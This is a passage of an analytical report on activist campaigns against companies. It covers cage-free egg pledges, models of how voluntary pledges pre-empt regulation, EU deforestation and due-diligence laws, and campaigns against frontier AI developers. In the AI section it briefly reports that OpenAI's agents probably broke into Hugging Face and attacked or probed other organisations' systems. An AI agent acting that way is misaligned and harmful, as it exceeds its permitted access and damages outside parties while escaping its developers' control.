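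The spending estimate also needs correcting, because Šimčikas counted only money spent by the end of 2018 and assumed that groups would do little to enforce the pledges afterwards. Groups have kept campaigning, so some of the follow-through since then has cost extra. Compassion in World Farming assumes that winning a pledge and enforcing it each account for half of the total cost. On that basis, the combined result falls to about 16 years per dollar, still within the original range.

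How long the changes last matters more than any of these corrections, and it is much harder to check. In an earlier estimate, Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, assumed that cage-free campaigns brought the change forward by five years, though he thought this very conservative. Using 5 years instead of 15 would cut every figure above by two-thirds. The estimate is also an average over past campaigns, and a donor today should expect less because the companies that were easiest to persuade have mostly agreed already.

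### Whether cage-free hens are better off

Hens can still suffer during the years of life counted as "affected." In cage-free barns they can walk, spread their wings and lay in a nest, but they often live indoors in crowded flocks of thousands. They may peck one another, sometimes fatally, and break bones when they collide with perches. Critics argue these problems cancel much of the benefit of leaving the cage.

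Open Philanthropy disagrees, saying that, according to the most comprehensive analysis so far, it is "not even close". *Corporate animal welfare campaigns*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2021 study by Schuck-Paim and Alonso that compared housing systems by estimating how long hens spend in pain of different intensities. The estimates include both injuries in barns and the constant frustration of life in a cage. But the result depends on how one weighs a short, severe pain against a long, mild one, which measurements of hens can't settle.

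The benefit also depends on which cage the hen would otherwise have lived in. The European Union banned battery cages in 2012 but still allows enriched ones, so a European pledge usually improves a hen's life less than an American one. Šimčikas's estimate gives equal weight to a year of hen life affected by either pledge. In Canada, many farmers have moved from battery cages to enriched cages, which give each hen only about 20 per cent more space. 18 per cent of hens there are cage-free.

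Some animal rights activists objected instead that better conditions might make people more comfortable eating eggs. Wayne Hsiung, an early opponent of the campaigns, has since called them "likely the most successful campaign in animal rights history" in terms of their influence on the industry. That doesn't show whether people will eat more eggs because they feel better about them. Šimčikas left such effects out of the estimate but thought they could matter more than the direct benefit to hens.

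## Deciding when to seek a law: whether company promises lead to regulation or replace it

Target retreated from its cage-free pledge, but in Michigan it sells only cage-free eggs because state law bans the sale of other eggs. A law also binds companies that never promised anything. Campaigners therefore often want a law eventually, and they have to decide whether winning promises from companies first will make it easier or harder to pass.

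### How promises can lead to a law

A company that has paid to change its practices has a reason to want its rivals to pay too. In 2008 American timber companies joined environmental groups in supporting a ban on imports of illegally logged wood, which was made through an amendment to the Lacey Act, a law on trade in wildlife. The companies were losing sales to cheap wood from suppliers that ignored their own countries' logging laws.

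Companies that keep their promises also show what a change costs. Once several large companies have made the change, legislators can use their prices and profits to check an industry's claim that it would be ruinous, which is hard to do before anyone has tried it.

Companies that keep their promises have to work out definitions, cut-off dates and ways to check compliance, which legislators can copy. But those companies will lobby for a law that matches what they already do, so the law may require no more than they promised.

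### How promises can replace a law

Pre-emption is voluntary action by companies that weakens support for a law or prevents it. Neil Malhotra, a political scientist, writes in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies may go beyond legal requirements to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves. He gives the example of stock exchanges, which may prevent a tax by using circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall sharply.

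American video game companies did something similar in 1994. After hearings about violent games, senators had introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings. The industry set up its own ratings board that year, and the bill went no further.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* points out that research on this question has concentrated on how voluntary action changes companies' own lobbying. But voluntary action can also pre-empt a law by reducing demand for it, since voters may think the problem is solved and legislators may turn to other issues. Campaign groups can contribute to this, because a group that has announced a victory will find it awkward to tell donors that little has changed.

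### A model in which companies move first

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled pre-emption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to clean up voluntarily. Citizens who care about the pollution then decide whether organising politically is worth the effort. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a compulsory standard. If they don't, the voluntary standard remains.

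In a simplified version, citizens organise when

b × (L − s) > k

Here L is the clean-up that a law would require, s is the clean-up companies have already done, b is the value of each extra tonne to citizens, and k is the cost of organising. Suppose a law would cut pollution by 100 tonnes, each tonne is worth $1 million to citizens, and organising costs $30 million. If companies cut 70 tonnes voluntarily, the law would add only $30 million in benefits, which equals the cost of organising, so citizens would have no reason to fight for it. The companies would avoid cleaning up the last 30 tonnes and save their own lobbying costs.

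Citizens aren't worse off in this example. They get 70 tonnes without spending anything, whereas a political fight would have won them 100 tonnes at a cost equivalent to 30 tonnes. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also find conditions in which voluntary action leaves both sides at least as well off, counting the money saved on lobbying.

Companies offer less when organising costs more. If the cost rose to $60 million, they would need to cut only 40 tonnes, and if it reached $100 million, they would do nothing. A group that already has members, lawyers and a credible plan for a law can therefore expect better voluntary offers, even if it never uses those resources.

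The model assumes that companies clean up before citizens decide whether to organise, but campaigners usually get a pledge to do something years later. If they give up on a law in exchange and the company breaks its pledge, they get neither the law nor the clean-up. A pledge that pre-empts a law is therefore more dangerous than the pre-emption in the model.

### A waiting game with a regulator

In Egorov and Harstad's model, a company can change its practices at any point, an activist can start or stop a boycott, and a regulator, when there is one, can impose a rule. Each may prefer to wait for someone else to act. The regulator wants to avoid the cost of making and enforcing a rule, and the company hopes the others will give up.

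When there is no active regulator, a company changes its practices to prevent or end a boycott. Having this option makes activists better off and the company worse off. When there is an active regulator, the company changes its practices to forestall public regulation, and activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. The option of voluntary change then helps the company and hurts the activists, because it gives the regulator a reason to wait.

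Suppose a rule would cost the state $50 million to make and enforce, and each year without it causes $10 million of harm. If the regulator waits a year, it accepts that harm in return for a chance that the company will act and save the state $50 million. Waiting is worthwhile if that chance is more than 20 per cent (10 ÷ 50). A company whose chance of acting each year is slightly above 20 per cent can therefore keep the regulator waiting for almost five years on average, without promising anything.

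A boycott can change the regulator's decision by making delay more expensive. If it raises the annual cost of delay from $10 million to $15 million, the regulator should wait only if the company has at least a 30 per cent chance of acting. The boycott would therefore lead a regulator that puts the chance at 25 per cent to impose the rule instead of waiting.

How campaigners should judge a boycott therefore depends on whether a government is likely to act. If not, the company's promise is the main thing they can win. If a regulator is seriously considering a rule, a boycott that produces no promise may still have helped, and a modest promise may be a setback.

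### What people say after hearing about voluntary programmes

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that can demand environmental rules. The experiments measured how considering companies' voluntary programmes to limit their own pollution changed participants' support for stricter government regulation.

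Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter regulation in all three groups, even among activists. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Companies give in to campaigners more easily when their rivals face the same demand, but an industry-wide agreement is also the kind that most weakens support for a law. Losing that support may be worthwhile if the agreement is strong, but if it is weak, campaigners may have helped the industry escape regulation.

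The experiments measured what people said soon after learning about a programme. In a real dispute, campaigners can reply that the programme is inadequate, and journalists may later report that companies didn't carry it out. The effect on legislation could therefore be smaller than the effect on opinion, especially if the companies' failures are easy to see.

### Cage-free eggs: laws and pledges together

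Californians voted in 2008 to require that hens have room to turn around and spread their wings, seven years before McDonald's made its pledge. Most of the pledges came in 2015 and 2016. In November 2016, about 78 per cent of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs from tightly confined hens. In 2018, about 63 per cent of California voters backed Proposition 12, which required eggs sold in the state to be cage-free and set space requirements for veal calves and breeding pigs. Washington, Oregon, Michigan, Colorado and other states then passed cage-free laws.

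The pledges didn't prevent these laws and may have helped them pass, because producers who had built cage-free barns had a reason to want protection from cheaper caged eggs. Michigan's egg producers supported a 2019 law that gave them until the end of 2024 to stop using cages and barred shops from selling caged eggs from other states. But many of the same groups campaigned for both pledges and laws, and public sympathy for hens would have encouraged both, so the timing can't show how much the pledges contributed to the laws.

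Nearly all the states that passed cage-free laws let citizens put measures on the ballot. Groups in those states could go to voters if legislators lost interest, and could threaten to do so while negotiating. By Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's reasoning, this made a law easier to get, so a voluntary promise was less likely to stop the groups from seeking one.

Pork producers challenged Proposition 12, arguing that California was in effect regulating farms in other states, in violation of the Constitution's protection of trade between states. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork, but the state raises hardly any pigs. In May 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the challenge by five votes to four. The ruling also made the rules on eggs harder to challenge in court, because they too apply to food from other states.

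Governments can also relax or delay laws. Nevada suspended its cage-free requirement for 120 days in February 2025, when bird flu had pushed up egg prices. The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023 but missed that deadline. Nevada's suspension had an end date, whereas many companies that dropped their pledges during the same shortage never returned to them.

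### Forests: a law that followed broken promises

The Forest Stewardship Council and the Amazon Soy Moratorium came long before the EU's law on deforestation. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large manufacturers and retailers, promised to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. Its members missed that target, which made it harder to argue that companies could solve the problem alone.

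The EU's deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies must show that the goods didn't come from land deforested after the end of 2020 and that producers followed local law. As Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) explains, a company that first places such goods on the EU market must also assess its supply chain and file a declaration, and customs officials will check the declaration's reference number.

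Like the soy moratorium, the regulation sets a fixed cut-off date and excludes crops from land cleared after that date, even if farmers cleared it legally. It also requires companies to identify the plots where the goods were produced. Soy traders had already shown that they could do much of this, at least where governments kept good maps and land records.

The law was due to apply from December 30, 2024, but the EU postponed it by a year, and then by another year in December 2025. Nestlé, Ferrero and some other companies that had prepared for it opposed the second delay, while other businesses and several governments wanted more time. Companies that have already complied have a reason to support a law, but they may still lose to those that haven't.

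A third delay now looks unlikely. *EUDR 2026*, a post by SCS Global Services, a certification company with a commercial interest in the law, reports that the European Commission's review in May 2026 confirmed the December date and estimated a 75 per cent fall in compliance costs. By September, Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, had told Australian beef exporters to expect the law to go ahead. The law is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from December 30, 2026, and to most small ones from June 30, 2027.

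Its scope has changed too. HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026* (2026) describes a September decision to remove hides from the list and add soluble coffee and some palm oil products from the end of 2027. Removing hides leaves a gap, because leather is one way Europeans buy from Amazon cattle ranches.

The law's effect will depend on national governments, which have to enforce it. Ireland's bill includes fines of up to €10 million or 4 per cent of EU turnover, but it was still a draft at the start of December. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) warned in October that large palm oil companies risked violating the regulation. The law applies only to goods that enter or leave the EU market.

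### Factories: from codes of conduct to due-diligence laws

Clothing brands adopted codes of conduct in the 1990s, about two decades before governments began to require anything similar. In 2011 the United Nations endorsed principles under which companies should look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, try to prevent them and help repair the damage. France made this process, called due diligence, compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, four years after Rana Plaza collapsed.

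Germany first let companies carry out due diligence voluntarily. The government aimed for at least half of German companies with more than 500 employees to be doing so by 2020, and the governing parties agreed to legislate if voluntary action fell short. A government survey that year found that only 13 to 17 per cent met the standard. Parliament passed a supply-chain law in 2021, after dozens of companies, including Tchibo, had publicly asked for one.

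The German government had said in advance how it would measure the success of its voluntary programme and what would happen if it failed, so companies couldn't avoid the law just by announcing good intentions. Their weak response became an argument for legislation. Campaigners can ask for the same arrangement when a government prefers to try voluntary measures first.

The EU adopted a due-diligence directive for all its members in 2024, but began cutting it back before any company had to comply. In February 2025 the Commission proposed changes, citing competitiveness, and in April the EU postponed the first deadline by a year. In December 2025 governments and the European Parliament agreed on much deeper cuts, which became law in early 2026.

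| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | After the 2025 and 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Climate transition plans | Required | No longer required |
| Right to sue for damages | Common EU rule | Left to national law |
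| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Unilever, Nestlé, Mars and Primark were among the companies that asked the EU to keep the original rules. They had a modest interest in making their rivals follow the same rules, while opponents such as ExxonMobil had a strong interest in escaping the law. This weakens the idea that companies which keep their promises will win legislation for campaigners. Such companies may sign a letter supporting a law, but they have less reason than its opponents to spend heavily on lobbying.

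The cuts also show that a law can be less secure than a contract. The Bangladesh Accord has bound its signatories since 2013, through several renewals. The EU directive would have covered many more companies and countries, but by the end of 2026 it had not yet required anything of them.

### Whether campaigners should set rules for everyone

The Rainforest Action Network and Greenpeace are unelected, yet their demands can determine what a farmer may grow or what a factory must pay. Such private rules are no longer marginal. Abito and colleagues cite research by Vandenbergh showing that Americans spend more on private environmental inspections than on federal enforcement, and that more than half of 74 large companies held suppliers to environmental requirements stricter than the law.

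Campaigns may also push companies to spend too much on problems that activists care about unusually strongly. In Abito and colleagues' model, a campaign that only moves money from a company's owners to its workers or customers always reduces total welfare, because the dispute also damages the company. This result depends on treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, and Abito and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold if a poor worker gains more from a dollar than a shareholder loses.

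Michael Brune argued that his group could create "more democracy in the marketplace than in the government". A campaign does need public support, and a company can refuse its demands. But customers influence companies through their spending, so richer people have more say, and the people most affected by the rules may have none. Brazilian soy farmers, for example, weren't customers of McDonald's in Europe.

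Another reply is that companies weren't elected either, and their decisions already affect people who have no say in them. Abito and colleagues also point out that the alternative to private rules is often no regulation at all. It would therefore be unfair to compare a campaign with an ideal law that legislators won't pass.

The objection is strongest when a working legislature has considered the same question and decided differently. The soy moratorium, for example, penalised Amazon farmers for deforestation that Brazil's Forest Code allowed. Campaigners can still argue that Brazil's legislators gave too little weight to people elsewhere who will suffer from climate change. That is a reason for foreign buyers to refuse the soy, but also to compensate the farmers.

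Turning a private rule into a law doesn't fully answer the objection, because a law can also affect people who had no vote on it. Californians voted on how Iowa farmers must house pigs if their pork is sold in California, and the EU has set conditions for farmers outside Europe. But a law can be debated publicly, challenged in court and repealed. Campaigners can provide some of these safeguards by publishing their demands and evidence and by letting affected workers or farmers help write the rules, as the Bangladesh Accord did with unions.

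### When to go to government

A campaign group offered a promise can compare what it would gain now with what it might lose later. Let g be the reduction in harm that the promise would really bring, L the reduction from a law, and p the chance of getting that law if the group refuses the promise. If accepting lowers the chance to p′, the group should accept when

p′ × L + (1 − p′) × g > p × L

If a law would cut the harm by 80 per cent and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, a group that refuses a company's promise and holds out for the law can expect a cut of 32 per cent. If the promise would cut the harm by 30 per cent, the group should accept it unless doing so would reduce the chance of a law to 4 per cent or less. If the promise would cut the harm by only 6 per cent, accepting it is a mistake even if the chance of a law falls only from 40 to 35 per cent. The group therefore has little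 reason to worry that a strong promise will pre-empt a law, but it should be wary of a weak one.

Groups can also seek a law too early. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States and the main association of egg producers agreed to support a federal law that would have required enriched cages nationwide and overridden stricter state laws. Beef and pork producers helped defeat the bill, fearing that Congress would regulate them next. If the bill had passed, it might have made the enriched cage the national standard just before hundreds of companies promised to get rid of cages.

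Several signs suggest that it is time to move from companies to government:

- The companies that cared about their reputations have already changed, and those that remain have no famous brand, lender or customer to press.
- Companies that kept their promises are losing business to those that didn't, and are willing to say so to legislators.
- Enough companies have made the change for outsiders to know what it costs and how to check it.
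- Checking requires powers that only a state has, such as entering a factory without permission or keeping a land registry.
- Companies could keep the promise only by acting together, and competition authorities or hostile politicians are likely to attack them for it.
- The group has a realistic way to get a law, such as a ballot measure, a sympathetic majority or a government that has already set a deadline for voluntary action.

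## What campaigns against AI developers have done so far

Since at least 2018, campaigners have pressed frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Most concessions they have won were small or didn't last. The largest came from OpenAI, which needed state officials' consent for its plans.

| Campaign | Main demand | What the company did | Evidence that the campaign caused it |
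|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Cancel a drone contract | Let it lapse and adopted limits on military AI, which it dropped in 2025 | Strong |
| Google staff, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | Signed the contract | No concession |
| "Right to warn", 2024 | Let staff criticise safety publicly | OpenAI had already dropped its gag clauses, and later published a policy on raising concerns | Weak for the letter, strong for earlier press reports |
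| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government help with a plan to slow down | Executives called for slower development | Unclear, because security incidents came first |
| QuitGPT, 2026 | Stop using ChatGPT | OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract | Strong for the wider backlash, unclear for QuitGPT |
| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | Promise to pause if all rivals do | No promise | No concession |
| Hunger strikes, 2025 and 2026 | Stop development, or add a warning | Nothing | No concession |
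| UK legislators, 2025 | Publish safety reports on time | Google denied breaking its promise | Weak |
| Coalition on OpenAI's structure, 2025 | Protect the charity's control and assets | The non-profit kept legal control | Strong, through state officials |

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Days later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

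There is strong evidence that staff caused Google's decision not to renew its Pentagon drone contract. Greene reportedly gave the backlash as the reason (Fox Business, *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash*). *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) had already connected the principles to the staff protest in April 2018. But Google had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, so conceding cost it little. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so the concession probably did little to limit the military's use of AI.

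Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* describes how about 200 DeepMind employees, 5 per cent of its staff, had asked the company in 2024 to give up its military contracts. Their request did not stop Google from dropping the pledge.

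By April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) quotes their argument that if Google accepted such work, it could not know how the military was using its models or stop those uses.

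Google signed its AI deal with the Pentagon the same day. Under the contract, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* thinks this wording has no legal force. The contract also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

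About 5 per cent of Google's workforce supported the 2018 letter, compared with roughly 0.3 per cent for the 2026 letter. Google also had more to lose by agreeing to the 2026 letter's demands. Pentagon contracts of this kind were worth up to $200 million each, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and OpenAI and xAI already had classified deals. Google also risked the penalty the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic for insisting on limits, which was to label it a supply-chain risk and order the military to stop using its products.

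Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over the contract. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. In May a group of London staff began seeking union recognition. Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Neither the resignations nor the union bid is known to have changed the contract.

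### Why scarce staff may have more hold than customers

Turner (2026) argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so ten of them might have more influence than a large petition.

Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 a month on each subscriber, and losing one senior researcher would delay a model enough to cost it $50 million. That departure would cost the company as much as about 417,000 subscribers cancelling for a year (50,000,000 ÷ 120). The researcher may also take years of experience to a rival, whereas subscribers who cancel can return the next month.

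OpenAI's staff used their leverage in November 2023, after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. But Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and they had a financial interest in keeping the company intact. Employees who want a developer to give up revenue or slow down have neither advantage.

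Turner tried to recruit Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think he used his influence to stop Google's own deal. Dean left Google in August, after it had signed the deal, and Turner acknowledges that no public information connects the two. Nobody has reported that Dean threatened to leave over the deal, so the theory remains largely untested.

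A resignation is also a weak signal when people leave for many reasons. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned better offers, burnout and the chance to get shares in a rival before it went public. To have much influence, researchers would need to tell managers beforehand which decision would make them stay. Resigning is also expensive for them. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks of AI, left before his shares there had vested.

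### Two letters from AI workers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

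OpenAI made its clearest concession before the letter appeared. In May, Vox revealed that departing employees could lose vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI then released most former employees from those agreements. It responded to the letter by pointing to its existing anonymous hotline, and published its policy on raising concerns later that year. The letter may have contributed to the policy's publication, but the press reports better explain the end of the non-disparagement agreements. California's 2025 law on frontier AI went further by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks.

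The 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more support. Fortune reported on July 29 that more than 1,200 workers at companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta were asking the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down. They were pressing the government as well as their employers.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used nearly the same phrase when he called on developers to pace their work. The wording suggests the letter had some influence. But a few days before the letter, OpenAI had discovered that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident could explain why so many employees signed and why executives became more cautious.

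### QuitGPT and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

QuitGPT asked people to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app. Its first complaints were that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump, and that American immigration authorities used a recruitment tool built on OpenAI's technology. In early February 2026 it claimed 17,000 sign-ups. It grew quickly after February 27, when OpenAI announced a classified contract with the Pentagon just as the government was punishing Anthropic. The campaign later claimed 700,000 participants, then 1.5 million and finally 4 million.

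These numbers don't measure cancellations. By the time QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million, it was counting people who had shared its messages as well as those who had signed up or cancelled. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the end of February, so even 4 million departures would have been 0.4 per cent of the total. If 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost 3 per cent of its roughly 50 million paying subscribers. But OpenAI published no count of cancellations, so outsiders can't tell how many there were.

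The best independent evidence is an estimate by Sensor Tower, an app-analytics company, that American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on Saturday, February 28, rising 295 per cent from the day before. This shows that some users acted on the news, but not how many, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the same day, so people who wanted to leave ChatGPT had an obvious alternative.

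OpenAI changed the contract within days. On March 2 Altman published new wording, under which:

- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- This prohibition covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial suppliers, which the government can often obtain without a warrant.
- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, can't use the service without a further change to the contract.

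Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". This admission and the timing are strong evidence that the backlash led to the amendment. But QuitGPT was only part of that backlash. More than 900 Google employees had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, some of OpenAI's own staff had joined them, and lawyers were criticising the original wording. OpenAI also did nothing about QuitGPT's earlier complaints.

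The amendment addressed surveillance and left the terms on autonomous weapons largely unchanged. OpenAI published the new clauses but not the whole contract, and the work is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon is following the clauses.

### Marches for a conditional pause

Stop the AI Race, a group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, asks the head of every major developer to commit to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (group's website, quoted in Financial Express, 2026). This conditional pledge would require little of a company unless its rivals joined, but none of the companies had made it by the end of November 2026.

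Nearly 200 people marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. About 400 marched to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July. The group then planned to stand outside Anthropic every day until the companies met its demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026).

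Financial Express found no direct reply from the companies. The group's website cites Hassabis, who answered "I think so" when an interviewer asked in January about a collective pause. That was two months before the first march, and an interview answer isn't a public commitment. He also stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August, so he could no longer make that commitment in that role.

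Later protests in San Francisco were smaller. Dozens marched on September 17 and also called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes an October 20 walkout in 50 cities, which a new organisation called Irreplaceable arranged to demand action from Congress. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI as part of it. Since the main demand was for legislation, that protest shouldn't count as a failed attempt to win a promise from OpenAI.

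### Anthropic's listing and the hunger strikes

Around a hundred people protested outside Anthropic on November 19, the day it listed its shares, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. Later that day, members of a separate group, Stop AI, blocked the entrance. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that police arrested four of them at the building owner's request.

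Before the protest, Anthropic had acknowledged in its listing documents that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. It had also discussed changing its policies to keep humans in control, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*, so the protest can't have caused these statements. Coxon, who spoke at the rally, told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

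Two hunger strikes have also targeted Anthropic and DeepMind. On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic's offices to demand that it stop developing frontier AI. Trazzi began his strike a few days later at DeepMind's London offices, asking it to halt development if other companies did too. He stopped on medical advice after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter fasted for 30 days. According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the strikes received press coverage, but neither company responded.

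Elliot Callender, 22, began another fast outside Anthropic in late November 2026. He listed eight conditions, any one of which would end it. Anthropic could meet one at little expense by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Another would require the company to stop all AI development and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

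The warning is a better demand than Reichstadter's in one respect, because Anthropic could add it on its own and anyone could check that it had. But Callender would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set or if he found a better use for his time. This weakens the pressure, because Anthropic can reasonably expect the strike to end without a concession. He told Tom's Hardware that it would be "bad press" if he had to fast for more than 40 days (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was on his tenth day on December 2.

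### Watchdogs and scorecards

The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, checks whether AI developers keep their promises. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. xAI published one that August. Its publication is easy to verify, but xAI had already promised the framework, so the criticism could at most have sped it up.

In June 2025 The Midas Project and another group published the *OpenAI Files*, a collection of evidence about OpenAI's leadership and restructuring plans. OpenAI later subpoenaed The Midas Project and several other critics during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their criticism. The Midas Project denied any connection to him and objected that the subpoena also sought its communications with journalists and former employees. Watchdogs therefore face some of the legal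 risks that Greenpeace did, even when they only publish research.

Scorecards make developers easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade them in its AI Safety Index. OpenAI's grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C+ a year later, and Anthropic's from C to C+. The criteria changed between editions, and companies were preparing for new laws, so the higher grades are poor evidence that grading made any developer safer. A company can also gain points on a scorecard by publishing a policy it doesn't follow.

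In August 2025, sixty British legislators tried to hold Google to a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its safety testing. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a safety report. The legislators' letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, asked Google to publish such reports on a fixed schedule, treat any public release as deployment, and name the outside testers.

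Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It published safety documents with Gemini 3 Pro that November, which was closer to what the legislators wanted. The letter may have helped, but Google had already done the same for another model before the legislators wrote, and a California law was about to require developers to publish safety information when they released a new frontier model.

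### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later set up a business under its control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning that business into a company the non-profit would no longer control. A coalition of more than 50 California charities and community groups asked the state's attorney general to protect the non-profit's assets. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and others separately asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the non-profit in charge.

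In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. That makes the causal link between the pressure and the decision unusually well documented, although Musk was also suing to stop the change. Under the final agreement that October, the non-profit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and on safety matters directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests.

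Outsiders can verify these terms because the attorneys general published them, and the attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks them. But most directors of the non-profit also sit on the board of the business, so the committee's independence depends heavily on a few people. The coalition thought the settlement didn't protect the charity enough. The coalition's success also came mainly through public politics.

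### How much the incidents of 2026 explain

The security incidents are a serious rival explanation for what companies did from July 2026 onwards. OpenAI paused some training that summer and autumn after its agents had attacked or probed other organisations' systems, and it would have had reason to do so even without protests. The incidents can't explain Google's decision on Maven, OpenAI's restructuring or its amended Pentagon contract, because all three came earlier.

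The incidents also drew people into the campaigns. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week Coxon resigned, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Protests and company caution therefore rose together, which could make the protests look more effective than they were.

One way to separate the campaigns' influence from other causes is to compare what companies did with what campaigners had asked for. Stop the AI Race wanted a promise to pause if every rival did. OpenAI's pauses were temporary responses to its own failures, so they fit those incidents much better than the campaign's demand. The public calls for slower development are harder to judge, because over a thousand of the industry's workers had just asked for something similar.

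## Whether the findings hold for a few frontier AI developers

Campaigns against AI developers are too few, and overlap too much with the security incidents of 2026, to show how often such campaigns succeed. Most of the conditions that helped campaigns against retailers, traders and factories are present at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI for modest demands, but several are missing for a demand to slow down.

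### The conditions one by one

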